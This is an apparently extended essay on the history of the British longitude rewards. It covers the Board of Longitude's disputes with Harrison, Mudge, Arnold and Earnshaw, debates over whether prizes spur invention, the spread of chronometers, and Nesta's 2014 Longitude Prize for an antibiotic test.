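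Harrison disputed these results, claiming that on both voyages Maskelyne had seen land before calculating the observations he said he had used to find it. Harrison gave no evidence for this in his pamphlet, and he was hardly a neutral witness. If he was right, though, the results were much weaker, because an observer who already knows the answer can choose which observations to use and look harder for mistakes in those that disagree with it. Harrison's own side had left itself open to a similar doubt at Jamaica by not declaring the watch's rate beforehand.

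Harrison had given better proof of accuracy at sea than Mayer. But Mayer's widow, Mary, did not have to produce a second set of tables or explain them to a panel under oath, and Euler had no method of his own to test. According to Cambridge Digital Library, Mary Mayer wrote a letter in 1765 asking only for the transfer of the prize that the Act had awarded.

Part of this difference was reasonable. The tables needed no further disclosure, since anyone who had them could use them, and a printer could make a thousand copies as accurate as the first. A watch depends on workmanship, so a workshop could own one without knowing how to make another. Mayer's widow also received less than a third of the lowest reward, which fits the clause in the 1714 Act for useful methods that fell short of the reward tiers.

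The comparison is less favourable to the Board on whether the method was practicable. Maskelyne told the Royal Society after his voyage to St Helena that anyone with enough time and ability could now find longitude at sea, but the calculations were long. A French almanac gave him the idea of computing the Moon's positions in advance, and the Board published the results as the *Nautical Almanac*. The data for 1767 were ready for the printer by the end of 1766. The Board thus paid Mayer's heirs first and then worked to make the method usable itself, but it withheld half of Harrison's reward until he had made more watches.

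### Maskelyne as commissioner, tester and promoter

Maskelyne became Astronomer Royal on 8 February 1765 and attended his first Board meeting the next day. According to Higgitt (2015), the Commissioners at that meeting considered the Barbados trial, in which Maskelyne had been an observer, and decided on rewards. They also agreed that someone should be paid to produce an almanac for the lunar method. Within months it was clear that Maskelyne, who had published a guide to the method, *The British Mariner's Guide*, in 1763, would take charge of the almanac. He stayed on the Board until his death in 1811 and attended 150 meetings.

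Maskelyne's appointment looked suspicious to Harrison. Another candidate, James Short, was a telescope maker who had supported Harrison in print. Higgitt mentions that Short had annoyed Lord Morton, the President of the Royal Society, by opposing him over Harrison's reward, and that Morton recommended Maskelyne to the King. But Maskelyne also had a strong record as an observer and useful family connections. His sister was married to Robert Clive, a famous East India Company general, who later thanked the Prime Minister for helping Maskelyne get the post.

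Harrison accused Maskelyne of being "deeply interested in the Lunar Tables" and added that the public had already paid large sums for them. He seems to have meant a financial interest, but he named no payment to Maskelyne. The £3,300 under the 1765 Act went to Mayer's widow and Euler. For the *Almanac*, Higgitt says, the Board rewarded the people who did the calculations, not Maskelyne.

Mudge later published a similar accusation, that the Board had been paying Maskelyne for his work on the *Almanac*. Cambridge Digital Library's *Rough minutes* describes Maskelyne's concern about the accusation and a set of extracts from the Board's minutes, going back to 1767, compiled to document his role. Clerks often wrote up the minutes from Maskelyne's own notes, so this evidence is not entirely independent. Still, a regular payment over more than twenty years would have been hard to keep out of both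 the minutes and the accounts.

Maskelyne never published an answer to Harrison. Royal Museums Greenwich (2012) describes a draft letter in which he says he had planned to reply but decided that abuse "thrown out without probability or proof" needed no refutation. The blog dates the letter to about 1765, but the letter must be later because it refers to Harrison's pamphlet on the Greenwich trial of 1766–67. His silence was understandable, since he thought the charges absurd, but it meant that readers never got his explanation of how he had scored the watch.

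Historians at Greenwich now defend Maskelyne by pointing out that the Board supported both methods. The best evidence that he personally did so is his dealings with Earnshaw. Eóin Phillips, commenting on *Letter from Nevil Maskelyne to George Atwood regarding timekeepers*, notes that Earnshaw relied on Maskelyne for his introduction to the Board in 1789. Maskelyne kept helping him behind the scenes, and in 1793 wrote about timekeepers to Atwood, a Cambridge mathematician who worked with Earnshaw on the balances of watches. Someone determined to keep watches out of navigation would not have given Earnshaw this help. But Maskelyne gave it more than twenty years after the dispute with Harrison, when the *Almanac* was well established and timekeepers no longer threatened it, so it is weaker evidence of his attitude in 1765.

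The Barbados result is better evidence for that period. Maskelyne and Green made the observations that showed H4 to be well within the tightest limit, and Maskelyne sat on the Board that accepted the result unanimously. If he had wanted to discredit the watch by falsifying measurements, he could have done it then. At the same meeting, however, the Board also asked more of Harrison and began turning the lunar method into a public service. A judge who prefers one method can be scrupulous about measurements and still be stricter about what else claimants using the other method must prove.

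The accusation about money is weak, but Maskelyne did have a conflict of interest, because his reputation and much of his working life depended on the lunar method. *Managing, Communicating and Judging Longitude after Harrison, 1774–c. 1800* (Baker, Dunn and colleagues, 2025) states that Maskelyne and the botanist Joseph Banks, who became President of the Royal Society, exploited the Board to further their own interests in policy and organisation. Maskelyne's projects included managing the *Almanac* and its human computers.

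### The 1774 Act

Parliament rewrote the terms a year after its grant to Harrison. *An act for the repeal of all former acts concerning the longitude* (1774) repealed the old rewards but kept the clauses on the Commissioners' appointment and authority and on nautical almanacs.

The new Act halved the rewards and made the timekeeper trials much longer. The Board's later ruling on Earnshaw's watches refers to errors over periods of six months, whereas a voyage to the West Indies took about six weeks. This table converts the three accuracy limits of 1714 into time at the equator, on the assumption that Parliament kept those limits.

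| Largest error | Reward in 1714 | Reward in 1774 | Average clock error per day over six weeks | Average clock error per day over six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 miles | £10,000 | £5,000 | 5.7 s | 1.3 s |
| 40 miles | £15,000 | £7,500 | 3.8 s | 0.9 s |
| 30 miles | £20,000 | £10,000 | 2.9 s | 0.7 s |

A watch therefore had to be more than four times as accurate as the 1714 terms had required of Harrison's, and its maker would receive half the money. This was difficult but perhaps possible, since on the less favourable reading of Gould's figures for the Barbados voyage, H4 was 102 seconds out after 156 days, which is within two minutes.

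Claimants also had to submit two timekeepers made on the same principles, and the Board had to try both at the same time. A biographical entry on the watchmaker, *Mudge, Thomas*, which draws on a magazine article of 1795, explains that if both went well, their success was more likely due to the principles than to accident. This answered the worry of 1762 that H4 had been lucky, and part of the worry of 1765 that nobody could repeat it. It left open whether another workshop could make such a watch, since one maker could supply both. Two watches in the same room also go through the same weather, so their successes are less independent than successes on two separate voyages.

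The trial now began with a year at Greenwich, and any sea trial came later. This settled the Board's quarrel with Harrison over whether a successful voyage was enough. It also gave the Board months of readings to find a watch's rate, instead of the nine days at Portsmouth that had spoiled the Jamaica trial. Watchmakers who entered after 1774 could not object as Harrison had in 1767, when he refused a ten-month trial at Greenwich, arguing that Parliament had promised him something else.

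The Act's main improvement was to announce these conditions in advance. Parliament may have lowered the rewards because it thought a watch was worth less as a discovery now that Harrison had shown it to be possible. The reduction doesn't seem to have been a response to any complaint about testing.

The Act left two problems unresolved. Maskelyne still ran the trials and sat among the judges, and the two sides could still disagree about which rate to use when scoring a watch.

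### Mudge's appeal to Parliament

Mudge, one of the watchmakers who had heard Harrison's disclosure, left his business in 1771 and moved to Plymouth to work on a marine timekeeper. Thomas Hornsby, the professor of astronomy at Oxford, tried the first one for four months and found it very accurate, according to *Mudge, Thomas*. Maskelyne then tested it at Greenwich, and the Board gave Mudge £500 as a progress payment towards a second. He made two more, which the Captain Cook Society's *George Gilpin* calls "blue" and "green".

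The full title of Maskelyne's pamphlet, *An Answer To A Pamphlet Entitled 'A Narrative of Facts'*, mentions one trial of the first timekeeper and three trials of the other two between 1774 and 1790. The biographical entry, which is very favorable to Mudge, describes only the last trial of those two.

About two weeks before that trial ended in July 1790, according to the same friendly account, Maskelyne gave the Board such a favourable report that the Commissioners said they would ask the Admiralty for a ship at their next meeting. At that meeting Maskelyne produced calculations showing that neither timekeeper had stayed within any of the limits, and later in the year the Board decided against further trials. The first report came before the trial was over, so it could not have been the final score, although the reversal looks bad. If the account is right, the Board's mistake was to promise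 the next stage before anyone had calculated the results.

#### How the rate decided the score

Mudge had been objecting to the Board's trial method since the 1770s, and after the refusal his son, also named Thomas, argued the case in print. *A reply to the Answer of the Rev. Dr. Maskelyne, Astronomer Royal* (1792), by Mudge and Count de Brühl, included a short explanation of the proper ways to calculate a mean daily rate. Harrison had attacked Maskelyne's choice of rate in print 25 years earlier. De Brühl, a Saxon diplomat with a good knowledge of mechanics, had been the elder Mudge's patron for thirty years.

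The daily rate an examiner applies can determine whether a timekeeper passes. Suppose a timekeeper's gain rises steadily from 2 seconds a day to 5 over a six-month trial. If the examiner applies the starting rate throughout, the timekeeper finishes 273 seconds out, or 1.14 degrees, and fails all three tiers. If the examiner applies the average rate of 3.5 seconds a day, it finishes with no error, is never more than about 68 seconds out during the trial, and meets the tightest limit.

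Maskelyne may have scored Mudge's timekeepers as he had scored H4, by carrying the rate from one period into the next. If so, he was probably right in principle, since a navigator has to rely on an earlier rate. But a navigator would seldom sail for six months without reaching a port of known longitude and checking the watch. How often to allow such a correction depends on the Navy's needs rather than on astronomy. The long argument in print suggests that the Act had not settled the matter clearly enough for both sides to accept.

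#### The Commons overrules the Board

In July 1791 the younger Mudge asked the Board for a discretionary reward. He accepted that the timekeepers had officially failed, but argued that the Board itself considered them better than any earlier ones. His father had spent nearly twenty years on them, and the first had been going well for more than sixteen. He offered to have his father explain how they worked in return for a reward, but the Board refused.

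He then petitioned the House of Commons and accused Maskelyne of deliberately using faulty methods. The Commons took up the case in 1793. Banks defended the Board and Maskelyne, and a committee of the Board signed a statement of its objections, which survives as the Board of Longitude's *Report outlining objections to Mr Mudge's pretensions to a reward from parliament* (1793). The Commons nevertheless voted Mudge £2,500 by a large majority, which brought his total to £3,000 with the earlier £500. He died the following year.

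The House of Commons told its select committee, which reported on 11 June 1793, to enquire into the principles on which Mudge had built his timekeepers. The Greenwich trial, by contrast, measured how far the watches had drifted, with no credit for a good design that other makers might improve. Its limits also made no distinction between a watch that just missed the lowest tier and a useless one.

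Mudge's supporters also had evidence from ordinary use. Admiral Campbell took the first timekeeper to Newfoundland in 1784 and 1785, and it gave the longitude to within 1¼ miles on the first voyage and about 6 miles on the second. The astronomer Franz Xaver von Zach carried it around Germany, France and Italy, and found it as regular after a year of travelling as before. The waters around Newfoundland are cold and rough, so Campbell's voyages were in some ways a more useful test than months in an observatory. But Campbell used a different timekeeper from the pair that failed, and nobody had designed his voyages as a formal trial.

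Parliament was right that narrowly failing the Greenwich trials did not make Mudge's work worthless. It is less clear whether his principles deserved the money. *Arnold & Earnshaw*, an article on an antique watch website, says that from about 1800 the standard marine chronometer had a different design, with Earnshaw's forms of the balance and escapement. A committee can examine a mechanism and hear experts praise it, but it cannot easily tell whether other workshops will want to copy it.

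### Arnold, Earnshaw and the spring detent escapement

An escapement is the part of a watch that releases the gears one step at a time and gives the balance a small push to keep it swinging. These pushes can disturb the timekeeping, so a good escapement touches the balance as little as possible. In a spring detent escapement, a small catch on a thin spring holds the last wheel still while the balance swings freely. Once in each full swing, the balance moves the catch aside. One tooth escapes and pushes the balance, and the spring returns the catch in time to stop the next tooth.

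John Arnold patented a version in 1782. Earnshaw claimed that Arnold had seen it in another watchmaker's shop rather than discovering it himself. Cambridge Digital Library's *Papers regarding Arnold and Earnshaw's chronometers and claims for reward* traces the quarrel from there. For twenty years the Board did not have to decide who was right, because it was testing watches, not ruling on patents.

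Maskelyne kept two of Earnshaw's watches on trial at Greenwich from 24 July 1801 to 24 November 1802 and reported on them to the Board. The minute in Cambridge Digital Library records that their errors over six-month periods exceeded the Act's limits. The Board stopped the trial and refused Earnshaw's request to send the watches to sea. Up to this point, it had treated him as it had treated Mudge.

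On 3 March 1803 the Board voted Earnshaw £3,000, because his watches had apparently performed better at Greenwich than the others submitted. The Board's rough minutes for that day record a suggestion that his watches equalled any it had tested and that he should get what Parliament had given Mudge. The Commons had in effect set a price for a very good watch that failed the official trial, and the Board now used that price for Earnshaw's award.

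#### The hearing and the delay

The Board made the reward conditional on an explanation that other watchmakers could follow. Banks, who was both a Commissioner and Arnold's patron, challenged the decision at once, which brought the question of the escapement before the Board. Arnold had died in 1799, but his son, John Roger Arnold, had taken over the claim.

On 2 June 1803 the Board examined several watchmakers as witnesses, who often contradicted one another about the invention. The Commissioners also asked how many such timekeepers workshops could produce, what they would cost and whether others could copy them. The same questions had divided the Board and Harrison forty years before, but the answers were now more encouraging. Captain William Bligh had bought a chronometer from Earnshaw in 1791 for 40 guineas (£42), less than a tenth of what Kendall's copy of H4 had cost. Many naval and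 East India Company officers were buying timekeepers privately, and several wrote to the Board about how well the instruments kept time.

Cambridge Digital Library's *Remarks by chronometer-makers on Earnshaw's printed 'Explanation of Time Keepers'* points out that the Board had no official mandate to settle who had invented the escapement. It lacked the knowledge to judge which methods of manufacture would spread best and did not know which witnesses to trust. In March 1804 it ordered each side to build a large model of its escapement. Royal Museums Greenwich's *Model of Earnshaw's escapement* reports that Earnshaw made his roughly, mostly from scrap metal, and charged £53 10s., over five times Arnold's price.

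Both sides sent in written explanations in March 1805. The Board sent copies to fifteen reviewers, mostly watchmakers, and asked them to suggest questions that would make the explanations clearer. Banks, who was one claimant's patron, chose ten of the reviewers, and Maskelyne chose five. The reviewers would have to use the disclosures, so asking them was a good way to test for completeness, but a poor way to get impartial opinions, since they were also competitors and Banks had picked most of them. Some of the replies to Earnshaw were vicious, though his own text had frequently attacked his opponents' skill and honesty. Cambridge Digital Library's *Remarks by chronometer-makers on Arnold's printed 'Explanation of Time Keepers'* records a more useful criticism from William Nicholson, a journalist and inventor, who suggested that the Board would learn very little new from Arnold's account.

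The Board eventually awarded £3,000 to each side. The Times reported on Earnshaw's long-contested reward on 13 February 1806, almost three years after the first vote, and blamed Banks and the Board's secretary, George Gilpin. Gilpin had tested Mudge's timekeepers when he was Maskelyne's assistant. Earnshaw was still dissatisfied, and in 1808 he published an appeal to the public accusing some Board members and the Arnolds of cheating him. People still debate who invented the escapement.

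#### Why the Board's authority held

Baker, Dunn and colleagues (2025), in *Time Trials*, treat Mudge's dispute and that of Arnold and Earnshaw as contests over the Board's authority that reached Parliament. The first undermined that authority, and the second ended with its recognition.

The most likely reason is that the Board had stopped treating the Act's limits as the only basis for a reward. When it refused to use its discretion for Mudge, Parliament rewarded him instead. The Board gave Earnshaw £3,000 even though his watches had failed, which left him with a much weaker grievance to take to Parliament. Paying Arnold's side the same amount let the Board avoid naming the inventor based on contradictory testimony.

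The Board had also collected far more evidence from outsiders. By 1806 it had two working models, two printed explanations, and sworn testimony or written comments from much of the London trade. Its leading members took opposite sides, with Maskelyne helping Earnshaw and Banks supporting Arnold. That slowed the proceedings, but it made it harder to claim that one man controlled the whole Board, as Harrison and Mudge had claimed of Maskelyne.

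Neither watchmaker won any of the rewards that Parliament had advertised in 1774, and the £3,000 settlement was based on Mudge's case rather than a stated level of accuracy. A watchmaker deciding whether to spend years on a timekeeper could not have predicted that amount from the Act. He would have had to guess how the Board would use its discretion and whether one of its members would support him.

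## What the longitude rewards bought

The rewards that Harrison, Mudge, Arnold and Earnshaw argued over belong to a category that made up only about a third of the Board's known spending from 1714 until it closed in 1828. The share comes from the historian Derek Howse's totals, which Cambridge Digital Library gives.

| Use | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | £53,000 | 34% |
| Publications | £45,000 | 29% |
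| Overheads and salaries | £36,000 | 23% |
| Expeditions and experiments | £23,000 | 15% |
| Total | £157,000 | |

The publications returned £26,000, presumably from sales. Subtracting that leaves a net cost of £131,000, and rewards were 40% of it.

The totals understate early spending on the search for longitude. Many early records are missing, and before 1737 the Admiralty and others paid for sea trials through other channels. Most of the overheads date from the Board's last 25 years, when it had more staff and wider duties. By then it was also administering rewards for finding a northwest passage to the Pacific, according to *Book spotlight* (2025), an American Institute of Physics article on the new history of the Board. Some of the £53,000 may therefore have gone to polar explorers.

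The Board paid very little money on the terms Parliament had advertised. Harrison's first £10,000 was the only large payment to the four watchmakers that depended on meeting an accuracy tier, and he also had to disclose his design to get it. It made up about 6% of the Board's total spending. The watchmakers' other money came from progress payments, discretionary awards and separate grants from Parliament.

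### The *Nautical Almanac*

The *Nautical Almanac*, the yearly tables for the lunar-distance method, was the Board's most lasting publication, and new editions still appear. The £45,000 also covered accounts of voyages and the pamphlets the Commissioners issued in their quarrels with Harrison and Mudge.

The best evidence that navigators used the tables comes from the East India Company, which ran Britain's trade with Asia. From 1768 it required new officers to know how to find longitude by lunar distances, according to *Safety at Sea during the Industrial Revolution* (Kelly, Ó Gráda and Solar, 2021). *Solving the longitude puzzle* (Miotto and Pascali, 2025) cites a study of logs from more than 580 Company voyages. In 1780, 52% of the longitudes in those logs came from lunar observations and the rest from dead reckoning.

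The skill did not spread far beyond such crews, and the Company's officers may have let it lapse once they had chronometers. In 1795 an astronomer aboard a Company ship recalled that perhaps fewer than ten people in its "immense fleet" could make a lunar observation.

James Cook used both methods the Board had paid for, the lunar tables and the watch, and his crews got more from the two together than they would have from either alone. According to Schaffer, Cook's navigators relied on dead reckoning for a few days at a time and took a position with the watch every few weeks. Periodically they worked out the longitude from the Moon and reset the watch.

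### Evidence on inventors and patents

Economists have studied whether the Board's money drew people into making chronometers. Burton and Nicholas (2017), in *Prizes, patents and the search for longitude*, assembled a dataset of marine chronometer inventors and found that these inventors patented often, which the prize rules allowed. They argue that the prize brought in key inventors, that progress payments helped fund research, and that patents led inventors to disclose their designs.

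The earlier working paper, *Prizes, Patents and the Search for Longitude* (Nicholas, 2015), was less favourable to the Board. It reported that the timing of progress payments did not systematically influence entry into the field or patenting. Patents increased after the Board was abolished, as makers kept refining the chronometer.

These findings can both be right. Progress payments have dates, so a researcher can check whether more inventors entered the field after the Board paid someone. The £20,000 offer stood unchanged for sixty years, so there are no years without it to compare. The claim that it attracted "key inventors" has to rest largely on the histories of two or three people, who might not show up in an average. Progress payments could also have helped the people who received them without attracting anyone else. The result about timing is therefore weak evidence against the prize,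 but the claim in its favour is harder to test.

The Board refused to help patentees with their schemes, although it later rewarded Arnold's side for an escapement he had patented. If customers wanted an instrument, a patent gave its maker income that did not depend on the Commissioners' opinion. In the 1730s sea clocks had almost no market because nobody had made one that worked. Public money probably mattered most then, and patents and sales mattered more once captains were buying chronometers.

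### Howes: the grants did the work

Works in Progress' *Why innovation prizes fail* (2022), an essay by the historian Anton Howes, gives nearly all the credit to the smaller payments. Howes thinks the £20,000 reward did little, although it was worth more than 600 years of a skilled tradesman's wages by the National Archives' reckoning. The Commissioners individually rejected over a hundred poor proposals and waited 23 years for one good enough to meet about. Mayer's lunar tables took 41 years to arrive, and Mayer had not been born when Parliament made the offer.

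Howes points out that the likely methods were already known in 1714. They were held back, in the words of the Act, by "want of money for trials and experiments". He sees the Board as closer to a modern research funder than to a prize committee, with Harrison as its first grantee. Earlier prizes in Spain, the Dutch Republic and France had failed, and he thinks the money for development made the British one different.

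The 23 years overstate how long the reward took to have an effect, because useful work began before the meeting that ended them. MacTutor's *English attack on the Longitude Problem* describes how Harrison came to London in 1730 with the best features of his land clocks and learned exactly what he had to do to win. Edmond Halley, then Astronomer Royal, advised him to look for money elsewhere before trying the Board, and he found some. With the reward in view, Harrison had finished H1, his first sea clock, by 1735, two years before his first grant from the Commissioners. The chance that he would win £20,000 may also have made his backers more willing to lend or give him the money, though that is a guess.

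Howes is more convincing about the years after H1. H1 was not good enough, and Harrison needed another 24 years and two more large clocks before he completed H4. He probably could not have kept going without an income. Up to 1760, the Commissioners paid him less than a seventh of the top reward.

Spain's grants to inventors had failed, however. Britain's must have done better partly because clockmakers and astronomers were much better at their work by the 1730s. The British also made fewer and better-chosen grants, at least in Harrison's case.

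Howes concludes that prizes suit the refinement of known methods and that a clear target can matter more than cash. His modern example is CASP, a contest held every two years since 1994 in which researchers predict the shapes of proteins. It has produced large improvements without a major cash prize. Accuracy to half a degree of longitude was a similarly clear target, and Parliament could have announced it without offering £20,000. It is less clear whether Harrison would have spent decades on it for the honour alone.

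### Khan: the case against administered prizes

Khan (2015), in *Inventing Prizes*, doubts the whole approach, including the smaller awards. She surveys research on inventors and industrial exhibitions in Britain, France and the United States and concludes that committee-administered rewards had several disadvantages, some of which may be inherent in deciding rewards outside a market. One was favouritism. Humphry Davy and George Stephenson both devised safety lamps for miners, but Davy, who was well connected, received £2,000, while Stephenson, who had little education, received 100 guineas (£105).

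Khan warns against assuming that the longitude prize produced the solution just because the prize came first. People had worked on the problem for more than a century before 1714, and a workable method promised large profits, so someone might have found one anyway. She also found that committees at the Royal Society of Arts in London credited their prizes with success even when they were claimed fifty or more years after being offered.

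Prizes can also discourage openness. Zachariah Williams, another longitude claimant, accused the astronomer Samuel Molyneux of stealing his design after examining it. Williams then became so secretive that others had difficulty judging his work. He may have been wrong about the theft, but an inventor who must show an idea to experts before anyone pays for it has good reason to worry that it will be stolen. A patent gives some protection, but it would have done little for Mayer, whose contribution was a set of tables.

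Khan's main theoretical point is that prize-giving is a repeated game, so if a funder withholds a prize from someone who has met its conditions, inventors will expect less from the next offer. In 1810 Napoleon offered a million francs for a flax-spinning machine. Philippe de Girard built one but never received the money, though his heirs later got a small pension.

Doubt about whether the judges will pay makes a reward worth less to inventors. Suppose an inventor thinks he has a one in ten chance of meeting the conditions for a £10,000 reward. If he is sure the judges will pay, the offer is worth £1,000 to him on average. If he thinks they will pay a successful claimant only half the time, it is worth £500, the same as if the funder had halved the reward.

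Watchmakers had reason to lose interest after 1774, since they had seen how Harrison was treated and Parliament had halved the rewards. But the best-known ones carried on, and Mudge had started his marine timekeeper in 1771, while Harrison was still fighting for his money. This is evidence against a large deterrent effect, though it isn't decisive, because nobody recorded the watchmakers who decided not to try. Officers were also beginning to buy timekeepers privately, so a maker could expect to earn something without the Board.

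Khan's statement that nobody ever officially won is true of the full reward, but it leaves out that the Commissioners certified Harrison's result and paid him half. His case therefore differs from Girard's, and the loss of trust was probably smaller, though Harrison did his best to publicize it.

### What would have happened without the £20,000?

The lunar tables would probably have appeared at about the same time without the reward. The French government founded an observatory to help sailors navigate by the Moon in 1667, eight years before the one at Greenwich. By the 1740s Euler and the French mathematicians Clairaut and d'Alembert were competing to explain the Moon's motion, which was one of the great problems in mathematics regardless of its use to sailors. Mayer built on Euler's equations. Howes adds that Mayer sent his results to Britain only after his friends kept urging him to, and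 then to the Admiralty. The reward may still have brought the tables to London sooner.

Harrison is better evidence that the £20,000 reward mattered. He made land clocks and had no obvious customer for a sea clock, and he came to London to learn the terms of the reward. His later conduct also suggests that the money was important to him. A smaller reward might have been enough, since Mudge and Earnshaw worked for years under an Act that offered at most £10,000, but they had Harrison's success to encourage them.

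If Harrison had never tried, someone else would probably have made a working marine timekeeper, though perhaps later. In France, Pierre Le Roy began designing one from first principles in the late 1750s, and Gould regarded him as the effective inventor of the practical instrument. Le Roy's work shows that the British reward was not the only route to a chronometer, but not that rewards were unnecessary, since France offered its own and Harrison had been building sea clocks for over twenty years when Le Roy began.

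The £20,000 reward probably sped up the timekeeper's development by attracting Harrison, and did much less for the lunar method. Such a large reward also needed judges, and the Commissioners whom Parliament appointed later paid for the *Almanac*, the copying of H4 and many voyages. Parliament could have set up a research fund directly, but it would have had to imagine the kind of institution that the Commissioners took half a century to become.

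### When chronometers became cheap and common

Harrison predicted that watches like his would soon cost about £100. Prices did fall to about that level, but later than he expected. By about 1790, East India Company captains were paying £65 to £105 per watch, and Earnshaw charged even less.

A ship needed three chronometers so that the navigator could tell if one had gone wrong. At the Company's prices, three cost between £195 and £315. A Company captain could easily afford this, since he could expect to make £5,000 to £10,000 from his personal share of the cargo, but a naval officer or the master of an ordinary merchant ship usually could not. *‘A Place for Managing Government Chronometers’* (Ishibashi, 2013) traces how slowly the navy acquired them.

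| Date | Use of chronometers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1770–1800 | 28 Royal Navy voyages carried them, 16 of these with instruments from the Board | Ishibashi |
| 1792 | Over 82% of longitudes in a sample of East India Company logs came from them | Miotto and Pascali |
| 1802 | 7% of British warships had one | Kelly and colleagues |
| 1821 | The navy owned 140 | Ishibashi |
| 1835 | The navy owned 356 | Ishibashi |
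| 1840s | European merchant ships completed the change | Miotto and Pascali |

Miotto and Pascali also repeat an estimate that the world had about 5,000 marine timekeepers by 1815, but they say no consistent production figures exist. The estimate looks high given Ishibashi's figure of only about a dozen a year in the 1820s for Arnold's firm, the navy's main supplier.

Reliability was an obstacle as well as price. HMS *Beagle* took 22 chronometers on its voyage around the world in the 1830s, with an instrument maker to look after them. Four went to a surveying expedition, and seven of the other 18 had failed by the end of the voyage.

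The navy's stock of chronometers grew quickly after the Admiralty began its own contest at Greenwich in 1822. Each year it bought the best chronometer for £300 and the second best for £200, sometimes with a £100 prize for the third, and it expected to buy at least ten in all. At least 82 makers took part by 1835. Paying all three prizes every year over that period would have cost £8,400, less than half of what Parliament had offered in 1714. This supports Howes's view that prizes work well for refining a known method. The promise of regular purchases must have helped too, and winners could advertise themselves as makers to the Admiralty.

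The contest ended because of cheating. Each maker could enter only one or two chronometers, but the trials could not show who had made them. Months of comparison with the observatory's clock measured only how well each one ran. In 1833 a rival complained that the firm of Parkinson and Frodsham entered at least eight a year, one of them under the name of a maker called Webster. The Astronomer Royal, John Pond, looked inside Webster's prize-winning chronometer and found the name Frodsham. Extra entries gave a firm more chances to win by luck, which was the old worry about taking 144 ordinary watches across the Atlantic. The Admiralty made entrants sign a declaration that they had built their own instruments. When another prize-winner turned out to have entered someone else's work, the Admiralty abolished the prizes.

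#### What the instruments changed

Kelly and colleagues found that ship losses and insurance rates on ocean routes fell by almost half between the 1780s and the 1820s. The rate for a voyage to New York, for example, fell from 2.1% of the insured value to 1.2%. Ordinary merchant ships had few chronometers in those years, and their masters still sailed to the latitude of their destination and then followed it east or west. Kelly and colleagues credit the improvement to stronger hulls, better charts and simpler navigation manuals. But good charts required accurate longitudes, which survey ships found using chronometers, so merchant ships could benefit from chronometers without carrying them.

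Miotto and Pascali give the chronometer a much larger role. They studied more than 287,000 logbook entries made between 1750 and 1855 by ships of the East India Company and four European navies. They found that ships became faster after 1800, in cloudy regions where the lunar method worked badly, and in the open sea rather than along coasts, as would be expected if chronometers were the cause. These ships belonged to organisations that could afford chronometers, so the result is compatible with the instrument's slow spread among merchants. They also suggest that the chronometer might account for about a fifth of nineteenth-century urban population growth outside Europe, but they call that calculation very crude, and it relies on weak population data.

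They also call the longitude prize successful because two working methods followed it. By that standard, the problem was solved in the 1760s, when H4 passed its trial at Barbados and the first *Almanac* appeared. For the East India Company it was solved around 1790, and for most merchant ships not until the 1840s. The delay supports the Commissioners' concern that one excellent watch was not yet a method for ships in general. It does not justify making Harrison wait for his money. Waiting until ordinary merchant ships adopted the chronometer would have delayed payment until more than sixty years after his death, and the later obstacles were mostly price, reliability and supply, which other makers had to overcome.

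## The Longitude Prize for a test of bacterial infection, 2014 to 2024

The 1714 Act covered price, reliability and supply only through words such as "practicable and useful". In 2014 Nesta, a British charity that promotes innovation, tried to spell out such conditions in advance for a new prize, also called the Longitude Prize. It offered £8 million for a quick test that would show whether a patient needed an antibiotic and, if so, which one.

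Laboratory staff answer these questions by growing bacteria from a patient's sample and trying antibiotics on them, which usually takes two or three days. Doctors therefore often prescribe before they know the answers, and needless antibiotics help resistant bacteria spread. The laboratory's results would be the reference answers for the new test.

Nesta and Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, provided the money. The Longitude Prize's *Prize Rules* (2014) set aside up to £2 million more for promising entries during the competition. The public had chosen the subject that June from a list of six, which also included dementia, clean water and flight without environmental damage.

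### Objections at the launch

Royal Museums Greenwich pointed out in 2014 that Harrison had received a lot of help, although publicity for the prize presented him as an unknown outsider. Halley quickly sent him to George Graham, a leading clockmaker who could judge his ideas and became his ally, and the Commissioners supported him for 25 years before the formal trials. The museum asked whether an outsider today could expect such access or patience.

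Falk (2014), a historian of science, reported in *Ships, Clocks & Stars* complaints that the public was too ill-informed to choose between six worthy causes, and doubts that a lone inventor could afford modern research. Falk suspected that the real purpose was to get people excited about science. A historian at Lancaster University (2014) warned that research often runs into dead ends, as it had with magnetic methods of finding longitude.

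The physicist David Deutsch had voted for antibiotic resistance, but objected that asking for a test kit specified one kind of solution instead of the problem. He was right that a quick test is only one way to slow resistance, and the rules list others, such as new drugs. But a prize for slowing resistance in general would have been very hard to judge, since nobody could have said how much of any change the winner had caused. Nesta compromised by letting entrants choose the infection and technology.

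### What an entrant had to show

Nesta published draft criteria and took comments until 13 August 2014, according to Times Higher Education's *Longitude Prize details published by Nesta*. The final rules had seven mandatory requirements. An eighth, that the test should record and transmit data, was optional but counted in an entrant's favour.

| Requirement | What the rules fixed | What they left to judgment |
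|---|---|---|
| Needed | Better than tests on sale on 18 November 2014 | How much it would improve antibiotic use worldwide |
| Accurate | No minimum figure | Whether users could safely act on the result |
| Affordable | Cheaper than tests of similar performance | Whether forecasts of the price were believable |
| Rapid | Under 30 minutes from the start of sample collection | Whether even that was fast enough for the setting |
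| Easy to use | No reliance on mains power | Whether people with little training could use it safely |
| Scalable | A plan for manufacture and global distribution | Whether the plan was feasible |
| Safe | A risk assessment | Whether the benefits outweighed the risks |

The time limit was the only numerical requirement that applied to every entrant. In 1714, Parliament had instead set numerical requirements for accuracy and left nearly everything else to opinion.

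Nesta had a good reason for setting no minimum accuracy, because the accuracy a test needs depends on the infection. A test's sensitivity is the share of infected patients it correctly identifies, and its specificity is the share of uninfected patients it correctly clears. If both are 90% and half the patients tested are infected, a negative result is wrong 10% of the time. If only a tenth are infected, it is wrong about 1% of the time. The harm from a wrong result also differs between infections. Still, the lack of a minimum left a test's most important property to the judges' opinion. Nesta could have asked each team to agree a figure for its chosen infection before testing, much as William Harrison declared the watch's rate before sailing to Barbados.

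Entrants had to submit their own sensitivity and specificity figures, with details of the patients, the samples and the reference they had used. They also needed at least three working units of a finished design. Outside assessors screened the entries, and a Prize Advisory Panel of specialists interviewed the most promising teams.

The rules then provided for independent tests of accuracy, normally on stored specimens, and of ease of use, along with a model of how the device would change prescribing. Nesta could skip any of these or add others "at its sole discretion". In practice, according to a Longitude Prize question-and-answer page, testers compared the devices with the reference standard in the settings where doctors would use them. This was a better test than using stored specimens.

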